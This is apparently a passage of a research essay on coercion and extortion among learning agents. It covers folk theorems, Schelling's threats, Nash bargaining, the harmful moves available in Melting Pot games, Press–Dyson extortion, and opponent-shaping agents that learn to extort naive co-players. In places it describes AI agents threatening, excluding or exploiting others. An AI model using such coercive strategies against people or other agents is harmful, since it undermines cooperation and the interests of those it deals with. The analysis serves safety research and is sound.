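This is an instance of the folk theorem, one of whose main versions was proved by Fudenberg and Maskin. In a two-player game repeated without end, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax value can arise in equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough. Each player complies because the other would otherwise hold it down to its minimax value. In the example with zaps alone, a worker that cleans gets 6, which is above its minimax value of 5, so an equilibrium can sustain this outcome. A worker that meets the demand costing 7 gets only 3, so no equilibrium can sustain that outcome. These results match the table because the worker gets more than its minimax value exactly when the demand's cost is smaller than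 $L$.

The theorem explains how selfish players can keep cooperating, but it applies equally to extortion. The same game can have one equilibrium in which both agents share the cleaning and another in which one agent does it all under threat. The theorem doesn't predict which of these a pair of learners will reach, or whether they will reach either.

Punishers also need a reason to punish. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's games, a player has to accept −2 in every round in which it holds the other down to 0. It will do that only if refusing would bring a worse punishment on itself, and whoever delivers that punishment must in turn face a still stronger threat. If players don't discount the future, ever longer punishments can supply these threats. If they do, the distant part of a long punishment counts for too little to sustain this chain of threats. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two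 players is that both minimax each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation, start again if either stops early, and then return to normal play, which is their reward for having punished. The zapping coercer hardly needs such a reward, because it gives up so little by punishing.

The argument changes if both players know when the last round will come. A punishment in that round can't influence anything later, so a coercer that cares about its own payoff won't accept a loss to punish, and the target can refuse safely. Both players can foresee this, so a punishment in the round before also achieves nothing, and the same reasoning removes the threat from every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small doubt prevents this. If each player thinks there is a slight chance that the other is "crazy", meaning that it follows some fixed rule of punishment regardless of its own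 payoff, then even a sane player has a reason to punish for most of a long game, to maintain that doubt.

A trained agent whose policy has stopped changing is rather like the crazy type. If its policy is to fire whenever the worker leaves the river, it will fire in the final episode as well as the first. But which round counts as the last depends on how the coercer learns. An ordinary learner credits a shot only with rewards from the same episode, so every episode has its own last round. With 20 steps to go, a 25-step freeze lowers the coercer's reward by 0.3 and can't lead to any more cleaning before the episode ends. For an opponent-shaping agent such as LOLA, the last round comes when its co-player stops learning.

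Folk theorems also assume that players can see what the others did. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that must remain in equilibrium at every sufficiently high level of patience. It shows that this requirement rules out some of the outcomes the standard theorem allows, and restricts outcomes more as players' information about one another gets worse, because it is then hard to get players to randomise as they should. Agents in Cleanup have a narrow view, so a coercer out in the field may not know whether the worker cleaned. It will then punish some compliance and miss some refusals, which makes punishment less contingent on what the worker did.

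### The promise to stop

A threat also needs an assurance that the harm will stop if the target complies. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". In the compliance condition, a low $q$ represents this assurance.

Zaps can strengthen the threat but also weaken the assurance that compliance will prevent punishment. Suppose that when the worker is frozen, the coercer picks 2 of the 5 apples the worker misses. A punished episode now gives the coercer a net gain of 1.4 instead of a net loss of 0.6. It would zap a refusing worker for the apples alone, so it no longer needs patience or a reputation to carry out the threat. But it may also want the apples of a worker that complies. The more it gains from zapping, the less reason the worker has to think that cleaning will stop it. At the extreme, the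 coercer zaps whenever it can, so the contingency is zero and the two agents are only competing for apples.

A demand can restore the assurance that a compliant worker won't be frozen, if obeying it keeps the worker useful to the coercer. A frozen worker can't clean, so a coercer that freezes its cleaner for half the episode might lose 4 points, half of its gain of 8, to pick up an apple or two. If the demand were to stay out of one half of the field, a compliant worker would produce nothing for the coercer, and only the points the coercer loses by firing would protect the worker. Late in an episode even a cleaner loses the protection of being useful, because the apples will keep growing for a while on the cleaning it has already done.

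Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from acting, from what he calls compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. Under a deterrent threat, the target can learn over time that it is safe if it stays put, because nothing happens to it while it does. A compellent threat is harder to arrange, because the coercer often has to start the punishment and continue until the target moves, and the target can't tell in advance whether the punishment will then stop. Keeping a worker at the river is deterrence, while getting it to go there in the first place is compellence. A learner that has never cleaned has no experience of being spared for cleaning.

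Freezing is poorly suited to compellence because it also stops the target from complying. Schelling cites a film scene in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The mate laughs because a man with his throat cut can't tell them anything. A worker frozen for 25 steps can't clean during those steps, nor can it learn that something it did during them ended the harm. A fined worker can start cleaning at once. An ordinary move may therefore need to be short or avoidable to work well as a threat, even though a longer freeze would raise $L$.

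### What the ban takes from the target

So far only the coercer has been able to impose fines. A rule against penalties normally applies to every agent, so it also stops the worker from fining the coercer. Suppose the worker could answer each punished episode with a fine of 6. The coercer would then lose 6.6 in each punished episode instead of 0.6. One episode of cleaning, worth 8, would make up for only one punished episode, compared with thirteen without the fine. In the calculation with $\delta$, the coercer would have to value the next episode at 45 per cent or more of the present one, up from 7 per cent. A patient coercer could still gain from the threat, but a short-sighted one would give it up.

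Harm capacity does not include this effect. The minimax calculation assumes that the coercer will do as much harm as it can, however much it loses itself, so the target's power to retaliate does not change $L$. In the example, the ban lowers $L$ from 11 to 5 but also makes the remaining 5 much safer for the coercer to use. The worker clearly gains on demands that would make it lose between 5 and 11. It may be worse off than without the ban on demands below 5, which zaps alone could already enforce.

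The worker also loses points by carrying out its threat to fine. If it gives up 6 points to take 6 from the coercer, the same rate the coercer had, a worker that is zapped and fines back ends the episode at −1, compared with 6 if it had cleaned. Resisting loses it 7 points, and each undisturbed episode it gains as a result is worth 4 points more than an episode of cleaning, so resistance is worthwhile if each episode of fighting leads to at least two undisturbed ones. The coercer could also respond with fines of its own, and the outcome would then depend on which agent can bear the losses longer. An agent with more to lose may prefer that nobody be able to fine.

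A worker that can impose fines also would not always use them. Schelling observes that slow pressure often fails to provoke the response that an open attack would. For example, landlords who want a tenant out cut off the water and electricity instead of dragging the tenant into the street. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as hostile. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the message worked. Similarly, a worker that has learned to fine agents that shoot it may have learned nothing about agents that stop sharing the work.

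The worker keeps some defences under a ban. If it can shoot too, it can zap back, though how much this hurts the coercer depends on how much the coercer earns by being active. It can also ignore the threat. Schelling notes that obstinacy or ignorance can deter someone from making a threat, because they foresee punishing at a loss to themselves and changing nothing. A worker whose policy doesn't respond to zaps will lose 5 in every episode for as long as the coercer persists, but a coercer that is learning has some reason to stop.

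### Threats as bargaining positions

The compliance condition treats the demand as fixed, but the coercer would like to choose its demand and threat together. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to cover such cases. As *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) describes the model, each player first chooses a threat. Then, knowing both threats, each demands an amount of utility. If the demands are incompatible, the players carry out their threats.

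Players choose their threats for their effect on the bargain rather than for what they would gain by carrying them out. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) models this as a game in which players choose what they would do if talks failed, then receive the payoffs of the resulting bargain. When two players can transfer payoffs to each other one for one, each gets what it would have if both threats were carried out, plus half of their combined gain from agreeing.

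The worker and the coercer fit this model if the coercer may send gifts that lower its own return by the amount they add to the worker's. The coercer's return without any cleaning is counted as 0. If the worker cleans, the coercer has 8 and the worker has 6, for a total of 14. In the first case, neither makes a threat. Without an agreement, the coercer gets 0 and the worker gets 10, so an agreement adds 4 to their total, and each takes 2 of it. The worker ends with 12, so the coercer gives it 6 for cleaning.

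If the coercer threatens two zaps, it would get −0.6 and the worker 5 without an agreement. Agreeing raises their combined payoff by 9.6, which they split equally. The coercer ends with 4.2 and the worker with 9.8, so the payment for cleaning drops from 6 to 3.8. The coercer never fires. A ban on penalties allows all of this, even though the worker, who cleans and receives a gift for it, ends up 0.2 below what it would have earned if left alone.

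Adding the fines back does not change the split. If talks failed, the fines would take 6 from each player, making the disagreement payoffs −6.6 and −1, but the agreed split would still be 4.2 and 9.8. In Nash's model, a threat gains the threatener half the difference between the target's loss and the threatener's own loss if it is carried out. The zaps gain half of 4.4, while a fine that takes the same amount from both players gains nothing. In this model, a ban on such fines would therefore not protect the worker, and neither would the worker's own fine.

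This result depends on Nash's assumption that players must carry out their threats if bargaining fails. Under that assumption, what the coercer loses by carrying out a threat matters only relative to the harm it does to the target. If the coercer can back out, the size of its own loss matters too, and the worker's fine could persuade it to give up. So when agents can't commit to their threats, a ban on penalties protects the target more, but it also deprives the target of a more useful defence.

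### Commitment and foresight in learning agents

AI agents may turn out to be unusually good at commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that an agent could bind itself to a course of action in ways that people can't, for instance by letting others read its code. Hammond and colleagues expect developers to want this ability, because an agent that can't make binding promises misses out on mutually useful deals. But an agent that can make credible promises may also be able to make credible threats. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. It works better if the attacker can commit to restoring the data, which is the assurance from Schelling's account. They add that a target can also use commitment to defend itself, as a government does when it refuses to negotiate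 with terrorists.

In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent's threats exist only as habits in its policy, which each update can change. The agents also lack the foresight that the theories assume. Nash's players work out the whole bargain before choosing a threat, and players in the folk theorem foresee a punishment that never has to happen. Schelling remarks that threats often can't control small children because the children lack this kind of reasoning. A naive learner responds only to harm it has already suffered, so a coercer will lose the 0.6 again and again while the worker learns.

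Whether the threat takes hold then depends partly on which agent changes first. Suppose the coercer zaps nine refusals in ten and never zaps compliance. A worker that is still refusing would gain 0.5 per episode by switching to cleaning, avoiding 4.5 in expected harm but losing 4 from the work. A coercer that considers only the current episode would gain 0.54 by not zapping. Under ordinary learning, the coercer's incentive to stop is therefore slightly stronger than the worker's incentive to give in, so the threat could easily die out before the worker learned from it. If the coercer also picks up 2 apples each time it carries out the threat, it gains by zapping from the start, and the habit can last long enough to train the worker. A coercer that takes account of how the worker learns doesn't need the apples, because it can weigh the 0.6 it loses per zap against all the cleaning that would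 follow.

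## Which ordinary moves can hurt a co-player, and what do they cost?

The losses from zaps in the worker's example were invented. In published games, the rules set how much a harmful move takes from its target and how much the actor gives up to make it, and both amounts vary widely. An agent can zap a co-player, block it from an area, use up or destroy resources it needs, or withhold work it depends on. Agents often combine these moves, for instance by zapping any co-player that comes near a patch of apples.

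### Zapping

Most zaps harm the target by keeping it from collecting rewards. The shooter moves within range, turns to face the target and fires. The target then freezes, or disappears from the map, for a set number of steps. An agent that picks an apple every five steps loses 5 points to a 25-step freeze, while an agent in a field without apples loses nothing. The shooter loses the steps it uses to chase and aim, but may make up for them by eating apples the target would have taken.

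*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of beam in its commons game, a forerunner of Harvest. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) has a much shorter freeze in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a 5-by-4 grid. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) keeps the original fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest. The table adds two games from the suite by Agapiou and colleagues: Allelopathic Harvest, where sixteen agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and Territory, where agents paint walls to claim them.

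| Game | What a hit does | Direct change in the target's reward | What the shooter gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons game (2017) | Removes the target for 25 steps | None | Time spent chasing and aiming |
| CleanUp-lite | Freezes the target for 5 steps; succeeds with probability 0.9 within two squares | None | One step per shot |
| Allelopathic Harvest | Freezes the target for 25 steps; a second hit within 50 steps removes it for 25 | −10 on the second hit | Time, with a 4-step wait between shots |
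| Territory | Removes the target for the rest of the episode on the second hit | None | Time |
| Cleanup and Harvest with a fining beam | Nothing beyond the fine | −50 | 1 point |

A short freeze can still do a lot of harm if the shooter repeats it. A frozen agent in CleanUp-lite is immune until it thaws, but a shooter that stays close and fires whenever it can needs only 1.1 shots on average to freeze it again. The target would then be frozen about four-fifths of the time. The target can avoid this by staying more than two squares away. The apples grow along one edge of the grid and the river runs along the opposite edge, so if the shooter is among the apples, the safe place for the target is the river.

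The fining beam is a penalty transfer implemented as an environment action, so a ban that only switches off a separate payment channel would leave it in place. Perolat and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they chose a time-out over the fines used in experiments with human players, arguing that a time-out is more realistic because it affects what happens in the game as well as the scores.

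A designer could classify a move by deleting its direct effect on the co-player's reward and checking whether it still does anything. Without the 50-point fine, a hit from the fining beam does nothing, so the ban covers the beam. Taking a coin of the co-player's colour in Coin Game also subtracts points directly, but it counts as an ordinary move because the agent would still gain from the coin without that effect. The beam in Allelopathic Harvest harms the co-player both directly through reward and in other ways, so a ban could delete the −10 while leaving the freeze and the removal.

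A coercer could enforce fewer demands with a time-out than with the fine. If a target eats an apple every five steps, the 50-step removal in Melting Pot's Clean Up makes it lose about 10 points, a fifth of the fine.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) instead treat an action as a sanction if the game designates it as one and all the agents know this, even if it only delays the target's later rewards. A ban on sanctions in this sense would cover freezing as well as fining, but not undesignated harmful moves such as stripping a patch of apples. It would also stop agents from zapping a rival just to reach a berry first, which Vinitsky and colleagues say agents have reason to do in their games.

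### What agents did with the beam in 2017

The commons game gave early evidence of when learning agents find zapping worthwhile. Perolat and colleagues put twelve agents in a field where apples grew back much as they do in Harvest. Each agent learned independently by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward from each possible move. The researchers tracked the total catch, how evenly the agents shared it, how much time they spent in play rather than tagged, and how late in the episode they were still finding apples. The last measured sustainability, because agents that strip the field early collect nothing later.

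Training went through three phases. At first the agents moved at random among plentiful apples. They soon stopped tagging one another because it brought them no benefit, and they learned to head for the densest patches. By about episode 900 they were harvesting so fast that the apples could not recover. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples per episode as when they moved at random, and the field was bare about halfway through each one.

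The catch began to recover around episode 1,500. When apples were very scarce, agents discovered that they could tag a rival and eat the apples it would have taken. They gradually learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too. As in Lupu and Precup's Harvest, tagging kept enough agents out of play for the apples to grow back. The total catch ended slightly above its starting level, even though agents were tagging one another more than ever.

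How much a zap set the shooter back therefore depended on how many apples were available. When there are more apples than anyone can eat, removing a rival frees up nothing the shooter needs, and the time spent aiming is wasted. When apples are scarce, the shooter can gain enough apples to make up for that time, as the coercer did when it picked up the frozen worker's apples.

Perolat and colleagues repeated the training with the beam disabled. Sustainability finished considerably lower, and the agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. They could no longer hurt each other with the beam, but they could still do so by overharvesting. The beam had preserved the apples by keeping some of the harvesters out of the field, not because the agents had learned restraint.

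The researchers also mixed trained agents that tagged with trained agents that did not. After 3,000 episodes of training, an agent earned more by tagging, whatever the others did. Selfish agents would therefore all tag, although the group collected the most when seven of its members did not. Once more than five agents did not tag, each additional non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers.

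### Blocking and exclusion

An agent can keep a co-player out of an area only by standing in its way or zapping it as it approaches. The co-player loses whatever it would have collected inside while it is kept out. The agent's own losses depend on the map. If the area has one entrance, the agent can harvest inside and stop only when another agent approaches, but if it has several, the agent may have to spend most of its time patrolling.

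Perolat and colleagues tested exclusion by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. Across repeated runs, the armed agent learned to hold a territory. It moved around a smaller part of the map than the other eleven and collected more apples. Because it kept the others out, it could generally harvest slowly enough for its apples to grow back, while the other eleven stripped most of the map.

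The gap in returns overstates the harm the armed agent did. Agents without beams tended to strip the field themselves, so the eleven would probably have done badly even without the armed agent. Measuring harm capacity would require comparing their returns with what the same eleven earned in its absence. It would also require allowing for their lack of weapons, since eleven agents that could fire back might have overrun the territory.

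In a further experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied the walls. One map had regions with a single entrance each, and a second added denser, faster-growing apples in one of these regions. A third had extra entrances, and a fourth had no inner walls. Returns were less equal on the two single-entrance maps, where the first agent to learn to exclude others could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the plain single-entrance map, but never on the one with a richer region. Being first gave no lasting advantage on the other two maps.

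None of these runs shows coercion, because the guards had no evident demand. Each shot immediately removes a competitor for the apples, so the guard has a reason to fire whether or not anyone learns from it, and the shots need not be a demand to "keep out". A demand would be evident if, for example, the guard let in co-players that had cleaned a river and shot the others at the entrance. The experiments do show that learning agents can acquire the power to exclude, which a coercer could use.

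Later researchers turned these maps into standard tests. In Agapiou and colleagues' Commons Harvest: Closed, one agent can defend a room of apples, while the room in the Partnership version has two entrances and takes two agents to defend. An agent zapped out of the Partnership room always reappears outside, so a single hit can keep it out for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues say that agents could share the apples more equally by taking turns inside, but that they have never seen agents learn this spontaneously.

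An agent can also block a co-player using only its body. In the Crowded kitchen from the same suite, nine cooks share a room divided by a counter, with a gap wide enough for one cook at a time. An agent standing in the gap stops the others from crossing but gives up most of its own cooking. The others can work around this by passing ingredients over the counter. In Factory of the Commons, where agents feed cubes into machines to make apples, an agent can grapple and shove a co-player to keep it away from the cubes.

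Agents often get in one another's way without trying to coerce one another. In kitchen tests with competent partners, agents that moved at random scored higher than all the trained agents. Agapiou and colleagues explain that the random agents stayed out of the way, while the trained ones interfered with their partners.

### Depleting and destroying resources

An agent can hurt a co-player by eating the food the co-player relies on. In the Melting Pot version of Harvest, an empty square regrows its apple with probability 0.025 per step if three or more apples remain nearby. A co-player that tends an isolated patch of four, eating one apple and waiting for it to regrow before eating another, will collect about 25 apples over 1,000 steps. An attacker that eats all four gains 4 points in a few steps, and the co-player loses all future apples from that patch.

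The co-player can guard the patch or eat the apples first. Agapiou and colleagues note that any agent in a group has a reason to take the last apple rather than risk another taking it. Eating first secures the last few points but destroys the rest of the patch's value. Stripping patches is also hard to use as a threat, because the attacker can't restore a dead patch after the target gives in. It can only threaten the patches that are still alive.

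In Territory, an agent can directly destroy a co-player's source of reward. Agents claim walls by painting them in their own colours. The paint dries after 25 steps, and the wall then yields its owner an average reward of 0.01 per step, or about 10 points over 1,000 steps. If an attacker paints over the wall, the owner loses those 10 points and the attacker gains nearly as much. If the attacker instead zaps the wall twice, it disappears for good. The owner loses the same amount, and the attacker can pass through but gets no reward from the wall.

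An attacker can also zap the walls' owner. Two hits remove a player for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed. An owner with 20 walls and 1,000 steps left would lose 200 points, and the attacker could then paint the walls.

The most damaging of these attacks is a poor way to coerce an agent, because it removes that agent from the game and leaves it unable to comply. The first hit leaves the owner in play and might serve as a warning. Destroying walls one at a time suits a coercer better, because the coercer can stop after any wall and gains so little from each one that it has no obvious reason to continue once the target gives in.

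Small rule changes alter how much reward an attacker gives up by making these moves. In the earlier version of Territory in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a newly claimed wall gave no reward for 100 steps. An attacker that painted over a wall would have given up about 1 point of reward while it waited, compared with 0.25 under the later rules. The longer delay makes taking a wall relatively less attractive but doesn't increase the reward an attacker gives up by destroying one.

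Walls can provide some defence. On the Rooms map, players start in separate rooms and could stay there. An invader has to break through walls, which destroys them for everyone, and leave its own room unguarded. Agapiou and colleagues warn that one invasion can lead to others, because neighbours have an incentive to move into the empty room.

Against several attackers, though, a single agent may have little defence. In one Territory test, an agent faced four aggressive bots that had trained alongside others given extra reward for zapping. Even agents trained on this test did no better than agents that moved at random. The researchers used off-the-shelf learning methods, so a stronger learner might find a defence.

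Some destructive moves lose the attacker few points but can't be aimed at one co-player. In the five-player game Externality Mushrooms, an agent that eats an orange mushroom loses 0.1 points, and each red mushroom on the map then disappears with probability 0.25. A red mushroom is worth 1 point to whoever eats it. With twelve on the map, the attack destroys three on average, although red mushrooms can grow back when agents eat. The attacker can repeat the attack because orange mushrooms always regrow. But it hurts every agent that wanted the red mushrooms, whether or not that agent complied with a demand, so a coercer would find it hard to make the harm depend on one target's conduct alone.

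In Coins, the Melting Pot version of Coin Game, an agent can make depletion conditional on its partner's behaviour. Agapiou and colleagues included a harsh bot that normally takes only coins of its own colour. If its partner takes a single coin of the wrong colour, the bot spends 50 steps going after the partner's coins. If the partner has stopped by then, the bot collects coins of any colour for another 50 steps before it returns to cooperation. While going after the partner's coins, the bot neglects its own, though it still earns 1 point for each coin it takes. The partner does best by cooperating throughout. The threat consists entirely of ordinary moves, but the researchers specified the bot's behaviour in advance, and the threat only enforces a rule that the bot follows itself.

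### Withholding work

An agent can also harm others by doing nothing. In CleanUp-lite, each dirty square in the river lowers the chance of a new apple by a third, so three dirty squares stop growth. Dirt appears with probability 0.35 per step, so if the only cleaner stops when the river is clean, new apples stop appearing after about nine steps on average. The co-player can keep apples growing by cleaning the river itself, but then it has less time to collect them. Stopping also hurts the cleaner if it eats a good share of the apples, but it loses almost nothing if it rarely gets one.

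Withholding work becomes a threat only when the agent would otherwise have worked for its own benefit and stops in order to get something else. An observer can't see what the agent would otherwise have done, so that baseline is harder to establish than it is for a zap.

In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for 1 point. Gold gives 8 points to each of two miners, but only if exactly two agents mine the same piece within three steps. An agent that refuses to help with a piece of gold therefore denies 8 points to both its partner and itself. Both can limit the loss by mining iron, and the partner can look for another agent to help. Carrying out a threat to refuse thus means giving up a large reward, and the threat weakens as the number of willing partners grows.

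A third agent can do more harm by joining two others as they mine gold. If too many agents mine the same gold, it reverts to its original state and no one is rewarded. The intruder can thus deprive the pair of 16 points between them by firing its mining beam once, forgoing perhaps one piece of iron. The pair can try again, but they need to get away from the intruder or wait until it is busy elsewhere. This works without freezing or fining anyone, and it may look like a clumsy attempt to help.

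Refusing to help a co-player does less harm if the co-player can do well alone. In the Asymmetric kitchen, each of the two cooks can prepare a whole dish alone, though less efficiently. In the Forced kitchen, one cook can reach the tomatoes and plates while the other can reach the cooking pots and the delivery point, so neither can serve anything without the other. A refusal there stops all cooking for both.

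Some games also make it hard to leave a harmful partner. In Boat Race, two agents share a boat and cannot leave their seats until it crosses the river. The boat moves one place every three steps if both paddle together. If either agent flails instead, the boat moves with probability 0.1 per step, and a partner that has just been paddling loses 0.5 points. The flailing agent therefore slows its own crossing to less than a third of the normal speed. Its partner can avoid the penalty by flailing too, but it can't change partners until the next race.

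The agent that depends on help may also have leverage. In Daycare, a parent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs, but a child can reach only the shrubs. If the child eats nothing for 200 steps, it throws a tantrum that removes it from the game for 100 steps, during which the parent gets no reward from fruit. A child could refuse to eat from the shrubs until the parent fetched better fruit from a tree. Each tantrum would deprive the parent of reward for 100 steps, but the child would go without fruit for 300, counting the 200 steps before the tantrum. Agapiou and colleagues designed the game to test whether the parent learns to help and the child learns to show what it wants, and they do not describe any child using its tantrums this way.

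Their Clean Up bots come closer to a strike. One kind cleans only while at least two other agents are cleaning, and a stricter kind requires three. If the other agents stop, these bots stop too, and everyone's supply of apples falls. The researchers trained separate skills and linked them with hand-written rules, so this isn't evidence that agents would discover conditional strikes by themselves.

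The bots also show that such a threat can stop working in a group. When five suspicious bots share the river with two visitors, each bot counts the other bots' cleaning towards its threshold of three. Once all five have started, they keep one another cleaning, and the visitors can stop without setting off a strike.

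## Do learning agents discover coercion through ordinary moves?

The bots that retaliated in Coins and stopped work in Clean Up followed rules their designers had written. If learning agents can discover such threats on their own, barring penalties won't end coercion. They have come close in small repeated games, where agents that account for how a co-player learns have found ways to extort it using only the game's own moves. The evidence from grid worlds is more limited, and some of the best-known results show exploitation rather than coercion, because the victim would do better to refuse.

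### Extortion with two moves

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can extort another just by choosing when to cooperate and when to defect. In their version of the game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The players meet again and again with no known last round. One of their extorters looks only at the previous round and cooperates with these probabilities:

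| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Write $s_X$ for the extorter's average score and $s_Y$ for the target's. Whatever the target does, this strategy enforces

$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

The extorter therefore gains three times as much over mutual defection as the target does. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor.

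Press and Dyson call strategies of this type zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra behind them. When neither player changes its probabilities, the four outcomes settle into stable long-run proportions. Press and Dyson wrote any weighted sum of the two average scores, plus a constant, as one determinant divided by another. One column of the upper determinant depends only on the extorter's probabilities, and another only on the payoffs and the chosen weights. A determinant is zero when two columns are proportional, so the extorter can pick probabilities that make these two proportional, and the weighted sum is then zero whatever the target does.

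To get a factor of 3, take the extorter's gain over 1 in each outcome and subtract three times the target's gain over 1. Mutual cooperation gives 2 − 6 = −4. A round in which only the extorter cooperates gives −1 − 12 = −13, one in which only the target cooperates gives 4 + 3 = 7, and mutual defection gives 0. Divide each number by 26, then add 1 for the two outcomes in which the extorter cooperated, and the results are the probabilities in the table. (Any divisor of 13 or more would enforce the same relation.)

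The target does best by cooperating every time. The extorter then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, which follows from the first and third probabilities in the table. The other possibilities are worse for both players:

| What the target does | Target's average | Extorter's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

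No reply can earn the target more than 1.91. The target can raise its own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much, so a score above 1.91 would require the extorter to average more than 3.73. No mixture of the four outcomes produces both of those scores at once.

A learner that starts by always defecting has a reason to begin cooperating. If it cooperates once after a round of mutual defection, it gets 0 in that round instead of 1. With probability 7/26, the extorter cooperates in the next round, and the learner, which has gone back to defecting, gets 5 instead of 1 for two rounds on average, a gain of 8. The expected gain is therefore about 2.15, against a loss of 1. Press and Dyson simulated a target that kept making small changes to raise its score against an extorter with a factor of 5. In every run the target ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to the extorter's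 3.94, though they had no proof that this always happens.

Whether this is coercion depends on the baseline, meaning what the target would get if left alone. Two ordinary learners usually end in mutual defection, which gives each a payoff of 1. Compared with that, the target gains 0.91 by complying, so the extorter has made a stingy offer. Compared with mutual cooperation, the target loses 1.09 by complying and 2 by refusing, so the extorter has made a threat. The threatened harm is a refusal to cooperate, which is much like withholding work, and the baseline is hard to settle for the same reason.

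Another of Press and Dyson's results is more relevant to a ban. A player can hold its co-player's average payoff at any chosen value from 1 to 3, whatever the co-player does. For example, cooperating with probabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after the four outcomes, in the order used above, holds the co-player at exactly 2. A player could hold its co-player at 3 while the co-player meets some demand and at 1 after it refuses, which works like a fine of 2 per round. The demand need not concern cooperation; Press and Dyson suggest that it could depend on an arbitrary property of the co-player's last 1,000 moves.

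In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ordinary moves can do much of what a penalty channel does. They can't push the co-player's score below 1, its minimax value, and they work slowly because the averages take many rounds to form. The player also can't control its own score this way, so it may lose a lot while punishing. The game is unusually favourable to coercion through ordinary moves because every move directly changes the other player's payoff, whereas an agent in a grid world can be too far away to affect its co-player at all.

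As with the worker that ignores zaps, holding out for better terms helps the target only if the extorter can change its strategy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports something similar in laboratory experiments that paired people with computer players. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, extortionate strategies earned more than generous ones. More than half of the extorters averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

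### Agents that learn to extort

Press and Dyson derived their strategies by hand, but a learning agent has to discover that its moves in one episode change what its co-player does in later ones. Ordinary learners ignore this effect. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes two earlier methods that account for it without knowing the co-player's learning rule, which LOLA requires. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS, 2022) has an inner agent that plays the game and an outer agent that adjusts the inner one between episodes, based on how the co-player has changed. Shaper (2023) merges the two agents into one recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes.

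Meulemans and colleagues gave the shaping agent a better way to credit its moves. Their naive learner plays $B$ games in parallel and updates its policy after each episode on the average of all of them. The shaping agent updates only after a long series of episodes, so it can see how its co-player changes along the way. For a move in game $b$, it counts

$$\frac{1}{B}\,G^{\text{now}}_b \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B} G^{\text{later}}_{b'} ,$$

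where $G^{\text{now}}_b$ is the reward still to come in the current episode of that game, and $G^{\text{later}}_{b'}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b'$. Later rewards from every game count because the naive learner uses one policy in all of them.

The factor $1/B$ in front of the immediate reward matters because one move in one game has only a small effect on an average over $B$ games, so without the factor the immediate reward easily swamps the benefit of shaping. M-FOS, as Meulemans and colleagues reconstruct it from its published code, leaves this factor out, so with 16 parallel games it gives the immediate reward sixteen times too much weight. Their M-FOS agent defected from the start and earned less than agents trained with the new method. An agent can therefore have a long memory and a co-player it could train, and still fail to find extortion.

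In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues first calculated returns and learning steps exactly instead of estimating them from play. The shaping agents learned to extort naive learners, even when they started out always defecting. The researchers then fitted Press and Dyson's formula to the policies from 64 training runs. It matched them closely, but did not match 64 random policies. An exact match was unlikely because these agents maximise their reward over the co-player's whole course of learning, whereas Press and Dyson's strategies are designed for the long run after learning has finished.

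The result held up when neural networks learned from actual play, in series of 20 episodes with 10 rounds each. The shaper kept its co-player's defection low early in the series and exploited the co-player towards the end. This is the last-round problem again, since by then the shaper has little left to gain from what its co-player will learn. The same agent can extort a learner for most of a series and then take advantage of the habits it has taught.

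When Meulemans and colleagues took two agents that had already learned extortion and trained them against each other, both moved towards cooperation, because each one's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more. Groups made up only of shapers remained stuck in mutual defection, but groups that also included naive learners reached cooperation, because the naive learners gave the shapers a reason to stop defecting.

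This also helps explain LOLA's mixed results. A LOLA agent imagines its co-player taking some number of learning steps and chooses its own policy accordingly. Pairs of LOLA agents learned to cooperate when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues then trained a new naive learner against one of these far-sighted policies, which extorted it. The low scores had come from two agents trying to extort each other, not from a return to unconditional defection.

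### Cleaning and zapping

In CleanUp-lite, agents can freeze each other but can't pay or fine each other. Of these tests, it is the closest to the coercion that might remain under a ban on penalties. Meulemans and colleagues paired a shaping agent with naive learners for series of 100 episodes, each 64 steps long, with 32 games in parallel. The naive learners started with policies prepared in advance because learning from scratch would have been too slow.

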